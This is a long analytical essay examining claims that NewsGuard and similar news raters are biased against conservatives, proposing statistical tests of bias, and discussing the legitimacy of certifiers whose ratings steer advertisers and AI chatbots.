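Most of the critics' numbers come from the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that monitors the press. In December 2021 it averaged the NewsGuard scores of outlets already sorted by AllSides, a company that rates news organisations from left to right. Outlets on the left averaged 93 and those on the right 66, according to NewsBusters' *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today’s Perfect Score Unchanged*, an article on the MRC's own site. A year later the averages were 91 and 66, according to the Washington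 Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias*, and the MRC has since done a third study. The Daily Wire's *Media Ratings Firm Trying To Influence What News Sites You Visit* reported that the MRC also examined Ad Fontes Media and found that it marked 64 percent of left-leaning outlets as reliable and 32 percent of right-leaning ones.

Besides averages, the MRC compares the scores of individual outlets. ConWebWatch quotes many of these comparisons to criticize them in *The MRC's Loud And Lame War On NewsGuard*. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, and The Nation each scored 92.5, while The Federalist, a conservative site, scored 12.5. The MRC quoted Jacobin's praise of socialism at length but no false statement from it, so this comparison mostly shows that NewsGuard doesn't deduct points for being socialist. Comparing The Federalist with the business channel CNBC comes closer to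 testing for bias. By the MRC's account, NewsGuard marked The Federalist down largely for questioning mask mandates, while CNBC, which scored 95, had cited a study that found cloth masks only 37 percent effective. But reporting one study's result is different from arguing that a policy doesn't work, and a fair comparison would require reading the articles side by side.

USA Today kept its NewsGuard score of 100 after an audit found that some people quoted in its stories appeared to be fabricated. The lapse is serious, but a paper that admits to one reporter's fabrications could still pass NewsGuard's criteria on false content and corrections. The MRC would have a strong case for bias if a conservative paper had admitted the same thing and lost points for it.

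NewsGuard gave Newsmax 35 points in early 2022 and later lowered its score to 20. Newsmax told the MRC that it quoted leading medical experts, occasionally published experts who disagreed with government policy, and was the victim of a "leftwing media 'critic'". After NewsGuard cut Fox News's score from nearly 70 to 57 in July 2022, Fox accused the firm's managers of relying heavily on "left-leaning sourcing", according to The Federalist's *NewsGuard Downgrades Fox News* (2022). The Washington Free Beacon counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six who gave to Republicans. Those donations suggest a possible motive for bias, but they don't show whether any particular score was biased.

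Republican officials have taken up the charge. A staff report from the House Committee on Small Business (2024) described the rating organisations as steering advertising money with "an unavoidable partisan lens". James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, was more concerned with NewsGuard's government contracts. In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Demands NewsGuard Disclose All Government Contracts Amid Censorship Concerns*, he called the company a potential "non-transparent agent of censorship campaigns". This accusation is about independence, and it could be true even of a rater whose scores were fair. Ferguson, who later investigated the company as FTC chairman, wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that NewsGuard seemed to "give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. He was alleging unequal treatment, with NewsGuard overlooking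 in those outlets what it punished in others.

### NewsGuard's reply

NewsGuard answers mainly with counterexamples. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the FTC, points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the conservative Washington Examiner higher than the liberal Daily Beast, and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Daily Kos and the American Independent, also liberal, had received red "caution" ratings while the Wall Street Journal had a perfect score. According to InfluenceWatch, NewsGuard has even given the MRC's own website a high score. The pattern goes back to the company's first year, when Nieman Lab (2018) found that the Daily Caller and the Daily Wire had green ratings and the left-leaning Palmer Report had a red one.

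These examples rule out the crude charge that NewsGuard fails outlets for being conservative, but they are weaker evidence against the charge that it moderately lowers their scores. Fox now scores 20 points higher than MSNBC, but if it deserved a 25-point lead, it could still have unfairly lost 5 points.

Skibinski also called the MRC's sample cherry-picked. The first study covered 31 left-leaning and 24 right-leaning outlets, or 0.7 percent of the more than 7,500 that NewsGuard had rated. The MRC replied, correctly, that AllSides had chosen and classified the outlets. A bigger sample doesn't help NewsGuard much. Across the third of the database that has political labels, right-leaning sources average 26.4 and left-leaning ones 60.6, according to a third-party summary of the 2025 paper *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*. Both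 averages are far below the MRC's because the database contains many obscure sites, and the gap between left and right grows from 27 points to 34.

NewsGuard also says in its complaint that within a few months one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of bias towards them. Criticism from both sides does not show that a rater is fair, because rated outlets have reason to complain whether or not the rater is biased. For example, a rater that took 5 points off every conservative site would still get complaints from liberals.

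### Complaints from the left

Consortium News, a left-leaning site known for opposing American foreign policy, sued NewsGuard in 2023 over its low rating, alleging defamation and a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government. A federal court dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion. NewsGuard cites the ruling in its defence. The ruling supports the company's right to publish its ratings, but the court did not need to find them fair to protect them as opinion.

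A comparison of left and right would miss the bias an anti-war outlet complains of. If analysts gave too much credit to official accounts of a war, anti-war sites on the left and on the right would both lose points, and the gap between the two sides' averages might not change. In a related finding, the MRC reported that seven state-affiliated broadcasters and other outlets in countries it called "traditionally non-autocratic" averaged 98.6, according to ConWebWatch's *The MRC's Loud And Lame War On NewsGuard, Part 3*. Public broadcasters may well deserve that score. Testing the anti-war complaint would require sorting outlets by how they treat their own government's claims, which none of these studies did.

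### Why failure rates cannot settle the matter

A hypothetical rater scores 100 liberal and 100 conservative outlets and fails any that score below 60. The liberal outlets average 75, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds score between 65 and 85, and about 7 fail. The conservative outlets average 65 with the same spread, so about 31 fail. If the rater is fair, the conservative outlets fail more than four times as often because they do worse on what the rater measures.

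Now suppose the conservative outlets deserve an average of 70 and the rater secretly takes 5 points off each. The recorded average is again 65, and 31 fail. With a 10-point penalty, the two groups could be equally good and the records would still look the same.

| Average the conservative outlets deserve | Hidden penalty | Recorded average | Recorded failures per 100 | Failures per 100 without the penalty |
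|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0 | 65 | 31 | 31 |
| 70 | 5 | 65 | 31 | 16 |
| 75 | 10 | 65 | 31 | 7 |

If *m* is the average score a group deserves and *b* is the penalty, the share that fails is Φ((60 − (*m* − *b*)) / 10), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. The formula depends only on the difference *m* − *b*, so rating ten thousand more outlets would let us estimate that difference very precisely but still leave *m* and *b* unknown.

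NewsGuard's scoring method has no way to simply take 5 points off an outlet's score, but small misjudgements on single criteria can add up to the same effect across a group. If analysts wrongly failed 40 percent of conservative outlets on the 12.5-point criterion for handling opinion, the group's average would drop by 5 points, even if nobody intended it.

*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) faces the same difficulty with fact-checks. It found political asymmetries in which false statements Snopes and PolitiFact checked, but the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether this reflected the checkers' preferences or a real difference in how much misinformation each side produced. Nobody knows the full population of false statements, so there is nothing to compare the checked ones with.

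Other researchers have been less careful. Angermaier and colleagues grouped tweets by the political label that NewsGuard gives each outlet. In a random sample, the middle half of tweets linking to left-leaning outlets went to sites scoring 80 to 100, compared with 30 to 69.5 for right-leaning outlets. The researchers concluded that the asymmetry comes from the supply of news, although scores biased against right-leaning outlets would produce the same ranges. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) found 88 percent of Bing's left-leaning results in the highest of five score ranges, compared with 58 percent of the right-leaning ones. The researchers called it "tempting" to blame biased labelling, then pointed to how extensive and detailed the database is, which does not rule out bias.

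The best-known defence of NewsGuard has this problem too. In a press release, *NewsGuard* (2025), the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, announced that a study of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries had found no bias against conservative outlets. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, did test one kind of bias properly, by checking by hand which American, British and German sites NewsGuard had left out. They found that it missed almost none with substantial traffic and that the omissions didn't favour either side. So NewsGuard probably doesn't seek out bad conservative sites to rate.

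Jula Lühring argued that small partisan sites tend to lack editorial practices and transparency, so they score "objectively lower" on NewsGuard's criteria. Her argument assumes that the criteria are fair and that analysts apply them evenly, which critics deny. The team was more cautious in its conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), writing of the database that "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it".

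### Do the criteria favour one side?

The Daily Wire is a better example than Newsmax for anyone arguing that NewsGuard's criteria are slanted. Like Newsmax, The Federalist (17.5) and One America News Network (22.5) must have failed the criterion on false content. The Daily Wire must have passed it to score the 49.5 that the Free Beacon reported in June 2026. It lost the 18 points for responsible reporting and another 32.5 on some mixture of corrections, opinion, headlines and disclosure. NewsGuard therefore classes the Daily Wire as unreliable even though it judges that the outlet does not publish false content at a significant level.

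Liberal outlets can fall the same way. By the same arithmetic, MSNBC's 57 in 2023 included the 22 points for false content but not the 18 for responsible reporting. What matters is how often this happens on each side, and NewsGuard's data could answer that exactly. A score is a sum of criteria, so the gap between two groups' averages is a sum too:

gap = Σ *wᵢ* × (*pᵢ* for liberal outlets − *pᵢ* for conservative outlets)

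Here *wᵢ* is the number of points for a criterion and *pᵢ* is the share of outlets that pass it. If 90 percent of liberal outlets and 60 percent of conservative ones passed the 22-point criterion on false content, it would contribute 22 × 0.3 = 6.6 points to the gap. A gap that came mostly from false content would count against the charge that the criteria are slanted. If it came mostly from the handling of opinion, the next step would be to check whether outlets that fail on opinion also get more facts wrong.

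A slant seems most likely in the opinion criterion. The Free Beacon, which has 80 points, loses 12.5 for publishing conservative content without disclosing a conservative perspective. The rule is reasonable, and it helps explain how openly socialist magazines can score above 90. But analysts can apply it only to a perspective they notice. After the MRC's first study, AllSides commented that journalists tend to lean left and that NewsGuard's reviewers were mostly longtime mainstream journalists. Reviewers with that background may mistake the outlook of their newsrooms for neutrality.

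NewsGuard gave the New York Times full marks until February 2024, when it deducted the same 12.5 points for failing to handle news and opinion responsibly. According to NewsBusters, the MRC saw this as a belated admission. The deduction shows that NewsGuard can apply the rule to a liberal paper, but unless the paper had changed, it is unclear why NewsGuard took so long.

Some outside evidence suggests that conduct differs as well. Pew Research Center's *Coverage from news outlets with a right-leaning audience cited fewer source types* found that outlets whose audiences lean right were less likely than others to cite several types of source. NewsGuard's criteria reward a site for citing multiple sources and differing viewpoints, so conservative outlets could lose points even if they are scored fairly. Pew's count of sources doesn't show whether their stories are less accurate as a result.

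### Ratings by politically balanced panels

In an October 2024 Nature paper, Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and three colleagues tried to avoid the problem by changing who does the rating. MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes the design. The researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and sampled 9,000, half of whom had used a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

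To see whether the two groups had behaved differently, the team looked at the news sites each group had linked to before the election. It used 60 sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Because conservatives might distrust fact-checkers, politically balanced groups of ordinary people also rated the sites. Under both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. MIT Sloan later reported that the difference remained even when only Republican laypeople rated the sites.

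This is the best evidence so far that the disparity isn't simply a product of liberal raters. If fact-checkers had been marking conservative sites down for their politics, the difference should have shrunk considerably when Republicans did the rating. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023, showed similar associations between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

The study was about users and suspensions, so it can't show that any particular score is fair. It covered only sixty sites, already sorted into mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake. The raters judged whole sites, so they may have relied on reputation, and people may distrust a small conservative site because they have never heard of it. The difference between the groups was also so large that it could hide a modest bias. A rating firm could be right that one group shares far more bad sources and still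 score the Daily Wire 5 points too low.

Rand cautioned that the users weren't representative of Americans and that the data covered one particular period. The researchers did not rule out bias by the platforms, but they argued that unequal suspensions are not evidence for or against it. Likewise, the failure rates in the table above are not evidence of bias either way.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied X's Community Notes, where a note needs support from users with differing viewpoints to appear on a post. The notes flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones, although Republicans weren't meaningfully overrepresented among users. These flags don't depend on professional fact-checkers, but users still choose which posts to flag, and the study covers posts by individuals.

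*Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) found that conservative politicians in Germany and Britain shared sources of only slightly lower quality than their opponents did, while in the United States the gap was much wider. A rater biased against conservatives in general should produce a wide gap in every country. But NewsGuard uses different experts for different countries, so a bias limited to its American staff could also explain these results. The Complexity Science Hub also reported that left-leaning sources in Germany and Austria score nearly twice as high on average as right-leaning ones, so the small gap among German politicians may only mean that mainstream conservatives avoid the lowest-rated sites.

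### Tests that could settle it

Blind rescoring is the most direct test of unequal treatment. Analysts would score a sample of articles from each outlet with the names, bylines and page design removed, and the tester would compare these scores with the ones they gave when they could see the source. If blinding raised conservative outlets' scores more than liberal ones', the difference would estimate the hidden penalty on conservative outlets. The test could cover NewsGuard's criteria on false content, responsible reporting, opinion and headlines, which make up 62.5 of its 100 points. Disclosure of owners and reporters can't be judged blind, but a clerk with a checklist could verify it.

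The test needn't be large. Suppose the change from seen to blind scores has a standard deviation of 10 points across outlets, and the tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point penalty at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of outlets needed on each side is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 5)², or about 63. The total, about 126 outlets, is roughly 1 percent of the 12,765 websites NewsGuard says it has rated.

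Blinding can fail because a political article often reveals its source. Testers could ask analysts to guess each article's outlet and look separately at the articles where they guessed wrong. Testers could also write two versions of a story, making the same unsupported accusation against a Republican governor in one and a Democratic governor in the other, and give them to different analysts. Employment researchers use the same approach when they send out identical CVs under different names.

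In a matched-pair test, independent checkers would measure the error rates of real outlets, pair a conservative outlet with a liberal one that has the same rate, and see whether the rater scores them alike. If the checkers sample only a few stories, they will measure error rates badly, and the test can show a penalty against conservative outlets that doesn't exist. Suppose the conservative outlets really are 10 points worse and the rater is fair, but only 70 percent of the variation in the checkers' measure within each group is real and the rest is noise. Adjusting for that measure would remove 7 of the 10 points, and the remaining 3 would look like bias.

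An adversarial panel would also test the criteria. NewsGuard and a critic such as the MRC would each choose half the judges, agree on the outlets and the definition of an error, and say beforehand what result would change their minds. Lay people could do some of the judging. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) found that lay panels who read only the article could outperform one journalist but not a panel of two. Panels who searched for their own evidence could outperform three journalists, and searching also made their ratings less partisan. The study measured performance by agreement with other journalists, so critics would want a different measure.

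Some raters already use parts of these designs. AllSides asks people across the political spectrum to rate articles without knowing the outlet, but for political lean rather than reliability. It reports that 543 people took part in its August and September 2025 survey. Ad Fontes Media is closer to an adversarial panel, because one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one centrist analyst rate each item together, as its *MEDIAite Bias and Reliability* explains. Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* confirmed that more outlets on the left than on the right still rate as highly reliable. The company suggested that there may be too few right-leaning journalists and too little good right-leaning reporting. The panel's result is some evidence against crude partisanship, although the company picks the analysts and sets the criteria.

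NewsGuard contacts publishers before it rates them, and senior staff check each rating. Those steps can catch mistakes but not a bias that the staff share. Neither NewsGuard nor any other large rater appears to have published a blind rescoring for reliability, or let its critics choose half the judges. ConWebWatch points out that the MRC has never analysed the content of the low-rated conservative outlets to show that they are as reliable as the liberal ones.

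## Legitimacy: when a rating becomes power that needs justifying

Even if a blind rescoring showed that NewsGuard treats conservative and liberal outlets alike, its critics could still ask why NewsGuard should decide which publishers a chatbot reads. This question concerns its legitimacy, meaning its right to expect others to rely on or comply with its judgement.

### Accuracy, popularity and legality

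A certifier can be accurate without having the right to decide for others. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls the inference from "I know best" to "I should decide" the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. If the pope really did know God's will, Estlund thinks it would still be wrong to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because their doubt counts even if it is mistaken. But he gives no weight to objections that depend on a crazy or vicious outlook.

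Popularity doesn't give a rater the right to exercise power. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, separate having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, sorts the reasons for such beliefs into three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when an advertiser likes ratings because they prevent embarrassment. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, for instance of the way a firm's analysts work. Cognitive legitimacy comes from taking an arrangement for granted. Black (2008), drawing on Suchman and others in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, notes that cognitive legitimacy is the hardest to lose. People who have never thought about a chatbot's default settings could therefore go on accepting them for a long time.

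Legality is also different from legitimacy. The court that dismissed Consortium News's lawsuit confirmed that NewsGuard may publish its opinions, but the ruling gives nobody a reason to follow them. Conversely, Black describes how many companies in the timber trade accept the authority of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber without a legal mandate.

A certifier can make mistakes and still be legitimate. Estlund compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts. A jailer who thinks the jury got it wrong still has a duty not to free the prisoner, partly because trials are fairly good at finding out who is guilty. A coin flip would treat every defendant equally, but it would give the jailer no such duty. By the same reasoning, no one would have a duty to abide by a certifier's ratings if they were useless, however scrupulous its procedures.

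### From advice to rules

These theories mostly concern governments, and a rating is not a command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgements are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. A rater who puts a score beside a link claims theoretical authority, as a doctor does when giving a diagnosis, and the reader decides what to do with the score.

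The score gains practical force when somebody attaches consequences to it. Buchanan and Keohane say an institution rules if it makes rules and tries to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience, and most of the institutions they discuss have no police. The Millbrook Courier, the invented local paper that scored 55 for accurate but careless journalism, can ignore NewsGuard's rule about published corrections as long as the score only informs readers. If its advertisers pay only sites that score 60 or more, the paper has to meet enough of NewsGuard's criteria to reach 60 or lose the money, even if its editor disagrees with the criteria.

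A body can be legitimate in one role and not in another. Black cites the argument that ICANN, which manages internet domain names, is a legitimate technical coordinator but not a legitimate maker of broader policy, because few people can take part in its decisions. A rating firm that readers trust as a guide may also lack the standing to act as a gatekeeper. In Black's other examples, outsiders demanded more of a private body as its standards gained force. When the European Union wrote international accounting standards into its law, and the United States moved towards recognising them, both considered accounting expertise insufficient and demanded a new body to monitor the standard-setter's trustees. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, had to give up its blacklist of countries before the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund would help enforce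 its standards.

### Authority as a service

The most promising philosophical defence of certifiers comes from Joseph Raz, whose *The Problem of Authority* (2006) asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. In his "service conception", authority normally has to help people do what they already have reason to do. A person has authority over you if you would follow your own reasons better by obeying than by working things out for yourself. You then treat the directive as replacing your own weighing of those reasons, because adding it to them would count them twice.

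Most people want true answers about their health, and many can't tell a good medical site from a bad one. Suppose a reader choosing between two conflicting sites picks the better one 70 percent of the time alone and 90 percent of the time by following a rater. Raz's test favours the rater. But an epidemiologist who picks correctly 95 percent of the time would do worse by deferring, and so might a Millbrook resident who has read the Courier for ten years and knows its stories are reliable. Raz accepts that authority covers only the people it helps, and only on the subjects where it helps them. A chatbot that applies one set of weights to everyone can't make those distinctions, even if the weights improve the average answer.

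Raz also allows that on some matters, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. The encyclopedia gives the example of choosing a present for a parent, and political judgement is arguably another such matter. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's theory makes authority too easy to acquire. A client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, but isn't accountable to the adviser for ignoring them.

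Placani criticises the theory in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021) using a further condition, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate before they can justifiably follow it. A reader can check NewsGuard's record before deciding to trust its label, but someone using a chatbot with an undisclosed filter doesn't know whose record to check.

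### The central argument

Scholars of the European Union have studied a similar difficulty, because the EU makes many rules that voters influence only indirectly. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the distinction between output legitimacy, which depends on how well an institution serves people, and input legitimacy, which depends on how much people take part in its decisions. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added throughput, the quality of the process in between. She judges it by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

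A rating firm's claim is almost entirely about output, namely that its scores are good. It has little input legitimacy, since the public doesn't choose its criteria. (Letting the public vote on individual scores would hardly help, because a majority could vote down newspapers it disliked.) Outsiders also find the output hard to verify without a blind test of accuracy. That leaves the process carrying much of the weight, and the case for holding certifiers to procedural duties runs as follows:

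1. An AI system that uses sources has to give them some weight, even if the weights are equal.
2. Whoever sets the weights influences what many people learn and which publishers they read.
3. Where people reasonably disagree about the weights, expertise alone does not justify that influence.
4. A certifier therefore owes the people and publishers it affects independence, transparency and contestability.

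The conclusion needs more support, because "more than expertise" could also mean an election or a state licence. Buchanan and Keohane's account of accountability provides most of that support. They say accountability requires standards, information about whether an institution meets them, and somebody able to penalise it when it doesn't. Transparency provides the standards and the information, because the certifier publishes its criteria and reasons. Contestability provides a modest form of penalty, because the certifier can't simply ignore what the information reveals if a publisher can get a wrong rating changed.

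Independence matters because an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane cite the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its biggest donors. A rating firm that answers only to its subscribers could be very responsive to them and still give rated publishers no hearing. An appeal gives a publisher little protection if the person hearing it depends on an advertiser who wants the publisher removed.

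Someone who rejects NewsGuard's criteria can accept all three safeguards without agreeing that the scores are right. An election might also satisfy that person, but it would let a political majority decide, and a state licence would let the government decide.

### Checking claims instead of sources

An AI system can sometimes avoid judging publishers by checking their claims itself. For example, it can recalculate a percentage or read the court ruling a story describes, and in those cases the publisher's reputation hardly matters. Better models will be able to check more claims this way, so developers should need source ratings less often.

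But many claims concern events the system can't observe, such as how many people attended a council meeting or what a minister said in private. Its evidence is that certain sources reported them. By Bayes' rule, a report changes the odds that a claim is true like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance the source would report it if true ÷ chance the source would report it if false)

Suppose a claim starts at even odds. A careful outlet would print it 60 percent of the time if it were true and 6 percent if false, so its report multiplies the odds by 10 and makes the claim about 91 percent likely. A careless outlet would print it 60 percent of the time if true and 40 percent if false, so its report raises the probability only to 60 percent. The fraction in brackets is a weight for the source. A system that treats all outlets alike sets every fraction to the same value, so each of a propagandist's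 200 websites counts as much as a careful outlet.

The fraction of a publisher's claims that hold up when checked can differ by topic, and it doesn't have to come from an outside rater. Checking claims therefore weakens the case for giving each publisher a single score, but someone still has to set the weights.

### An opinion that buyers may ignore

Rating firms can reply that they only publish opinions. Advertisers and AI developers who dislike NewsGuard's scores can decline to buy them, and those who misuse the scores are responsible for that misuse.

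This is a good defence against the buyer's complaints, but neither the Courier nor the chatbot's users bought the rating. Users might tacitly consent to the filter by continuing to use the chatbot, much as John Locke thought people consent to a government by living under it. The philosopher A. John Simmons, whose conditions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, would count conduct as tacit consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how and when to object, and objecting isn't too burdensome. An undisclosed filter doesn't meet these conditions, since people can't agree to something they don't know about.

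The Courier may know about the rating and keep selling advertising anyway. David Hume compared such cases to that of a man carried aboard a ship against his will. He doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A bad alternative doesn't always cancel consent, though. People who buy health insurance to avoid ruin are still bound by the contract because they signed it, but the Courier never agreed to anything.

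The defence is right that the buyer shares the responsibility. Black calls this the problem of "many hands", in which it is hard to blame whoever wrote a standard for how others enforce it, or the enforcers for a standard they didn't write. NewsGuard's executives, for example, said that Microsoft hadn't told them exactly how it used their ratings. A developer that builds someone else's scores into its product has made its own judgement about which sources to trust. It should have to justify that judgement, while the rating firm justifies the scores.

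### Expertise in medicine

Estlund argues that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and that the doctor's expertise explains why it is sensible to consent. This is his answer to why we should demand more of someone who rates newspapers than of a doctor, which might seem odd given that doctors make life-and-death decisions.

Emergency medicine is a harder case, since doctors treat unconscious patients who can't consent. But almost all of those patients want to live, so the doctor can rely on a shared goal. Readers also share a goal, since they want true stories, but they disagree about how to recognise a publisher that provides them. Sensible people could think NewsGuard's penalty for mishandling opinion is far too large or too small. Public health is probably a closer comparison than emergency medicine. A city that adds fluoride to its water affects everyone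 who drinks it, so residents reasonably expect a public decision even when dentists are right about fluoride.

In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan challenged Estlund on this point, arguing that "because I know best" is a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He also found Estlund's alternative close to circular. Estlund lets expertise justify authority only if everyone whose view qualifies can accept the claim to expertise, so the result depends heavily on whose views qualify. This is a serious worry for certifiers, because a firm that could decide whose views qualify could disqualify all its critics.

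A looser standard than Estlund's is enough for the argument about certifiers, which requires only some clear cases of reasonable disagreement. People can reasonably disagree about how much weight the opinion criterion should have, but not about whether a site may invent quotations. The safeguards also give objectors much less than a veto, since a certifier can hear an unreasonable appeal and reject it.

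Caplan made a different objection in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He wrote that economists who block a tariff are mainly stopping the majority from bossing consumers around. A certifier could likewise say that it protects readers from people trying to manipulate them. This argument works well for covert propaganda. Hardly anyone wants a foreign intelligence service to pose as their local newspaper, so a certifier with good evidence of the deception can appeal to a reason its critics share. The argument is weaker for a ranking of Fox News and MSNBC, whose readers knowingly chose them.

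### Competition between raters

If a rating firm does its job badly, customers can go to another one. Black (2009), in *Legitimacy and the competition for regulatory share*, points out that regulators without a legal monopoly have to persuade people to follow their norms and may have to compete for influence. On this view, competition disciplines the firm as the safeguards are meant to, so outsiders don't need to inspect it.

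Competition makes firms serve their customers, and the customers here bear little of the cost of a wrongly low score. Take an advertiser deciding whether to drop a site. Let *p* be the probability that the site really is bad, *H* the harm to the advertiser from appearing on a bad site, and *B* the benefit of appearing on one more good site. Dropping the site pays whenever

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

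*B* is small because thousands of other sites can carry the same advertisement. If *H* is 100 times *B*, the advertiser should drop any site with more than about a 1 percent chance of being bad. An AI developer faces a similar choice when dozens of pages cover the same story and one embarrassing answer could make the news. Both the advertiser and the developer have reason to prefer a rater that excludes too much. The excluded publisher loses the most but is not a customer of either.

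Competition among raters would help readers more if they chose the rater themselves. It would still do little to help the Courier if most readers chose the same one.

### Three uses of one rating

The Courier's score of 55 can have very different effects depending on who uses it. A rough estimate of the damage is

loss = share of income that depends on a channel × share of that channel using the rating × cut made by those who use it

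All the figures here are invented, and they assume that income from readers rises and falls with readership.

In the mildest case, readers install a browser extension that shows the score beside links. If 2 percent of the Courier's readers install it and a quarter of those stop reading, the paper loses 0.5 percent of its readers. Next, suppose the Courier gets 60 percent of its income from advertising, and buyers who control 80 percent of that spending share one exclusion list. If the Courier is on the list, it loses 48 percent of its income. Finally, suppose a chatbot with more than a billion users leaves out sites that score below 60 without saying so. If 20 percent of the Courier's readers would otherwise arrive through chatbots, half of them through this one, the paper loses 10 percent of its readers.

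| | Browser extension | Shared advertising list | Hidden chatbot default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to use the rating | Each reader | Advertising buyers | The developer |
| Can readers see it? | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Can readers avoid it? | Yes, by uninstalling | They can still visit the site | Only if they find out |
| Can the Courier detect it? | Yes | Perhaps, when revenue falls | Hardly |
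| Loss to the Courier | 0.5% | 48% | 10% |

The extension needs little justification because a reader who disagrees can ignore the label, and the Courier can respond in print. Its maker should still be honest about its criteria and funding and correct its mistakes, as any reviewer should.

The advertising list costs the Courier nearly half its income, although each buyer may only have decided where to spend its own money. The paper can look for other advertisers when one buyer turns it down, but a common list closes most of the market at once. The same worry lies behind the US government's settlements with large advertising agencies. The Courier has a strong claim to notice, reasons and an appeal.

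The chatbot does less financial damage than the list, but it affects far more people. If the exclusion worsens one answer a week for one user in a thousand, that is over a million worse answers a week. Those users can't discount a judgement they don't know about. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution that persistently withholds the information outsiders need to evaluate it should be presumed illegitimate, just as a buyer suspects a used car if the seller won't let a mechanic look at it. A developer could overcome that presumption, for example by showing that publishing its spam signals would help propagandists evade them. But this wouldn't explain why it couldn't tell users that a filter exists or tell the Courier that it had failed.

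### What raises the burden

Changing one feature of these cases at a time shows which ones matter.

Concentration among raters makes wrongful exclusion more severe, even when it leaves the average loss unchanged. Suppose a list wrongly excludes 5 percent of sound publishers. If every buyer uses it, those publishers lose the whole market. If buyers are instead split evenly among five lists that make independent errors at the same rate, a sound publisher still loses 5 percent of the market on average. Its chance of being left off at least one list rises to 23 percent, but its chance of being left off all five is only about 3 in 10 million. The benefit of having several lists shrinks if they make some of the same mistakes, as raters who rely on the same fact-checks may do, and disappears if they are copies of each other.

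Users can't disagree with a filter they don't know about. If the chatbot said it had left out the Courier because of a score of 55, a Millbrook resident could ask for the paper's stories anyway. The filter would affect people who didn't care just as much, but those who did could do something about it.

A visible filter still needs a good deal of justification if people can't leave. Someone whose employer or school provides a single chatbot may read the notice but have no practical alternative. An off switch would meet most of that user's objection, but it would do little for the Courier if nearly everyone left the filter on.

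The cost to the rated publisher therefore has to be counted separately. If advertising supplied 5 percent of the Courier's income instead of 60, the shared list would cost it 4 percent of its income, and a short written appeal might be adequate. But a paper that loses 48 percent may close before a slow appeal ends, so it has a claim to be heard before the exclusion takes effect.

A certifier can also gain influence through other people's decisions. Researchers have used Media Bias/Fact Check to develop misinformation detectors, for instance, but Van Zandt could hardly have offered every publisher a hearing in case that happened. Whoever puts such ratings to a more powerful use should provide the missing safeguards or choose a source that already has them.

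## Independence from those who pay: Meta's fact-checking program and other funding models

A fact-check can take a reporter days, yet 96.4 percent of fact-checking organisations surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) said they put none of their checks behind a paywall. Someone other than the reader has to cover the cost, and for years the biggest funder was Facebook, now Meta. A funder can try to influence which claims a certifier examines, what it concludes, and what happens to a post or publisher afterwards. Meta left the conclusions to the fact-checkers, but it controlled most of the rest and could end the arrangement at any time.

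### How a post got its label

Facebook started the program in December 2016, after Russia had used the platform to influence American voters. PolitiFact was one of the first partners. By January 2025, Meta was funding more than 90 organisations that worked in over 60 languages, according to Michigan Public's *Meta built a global fact-checking operation. Will it survive?*

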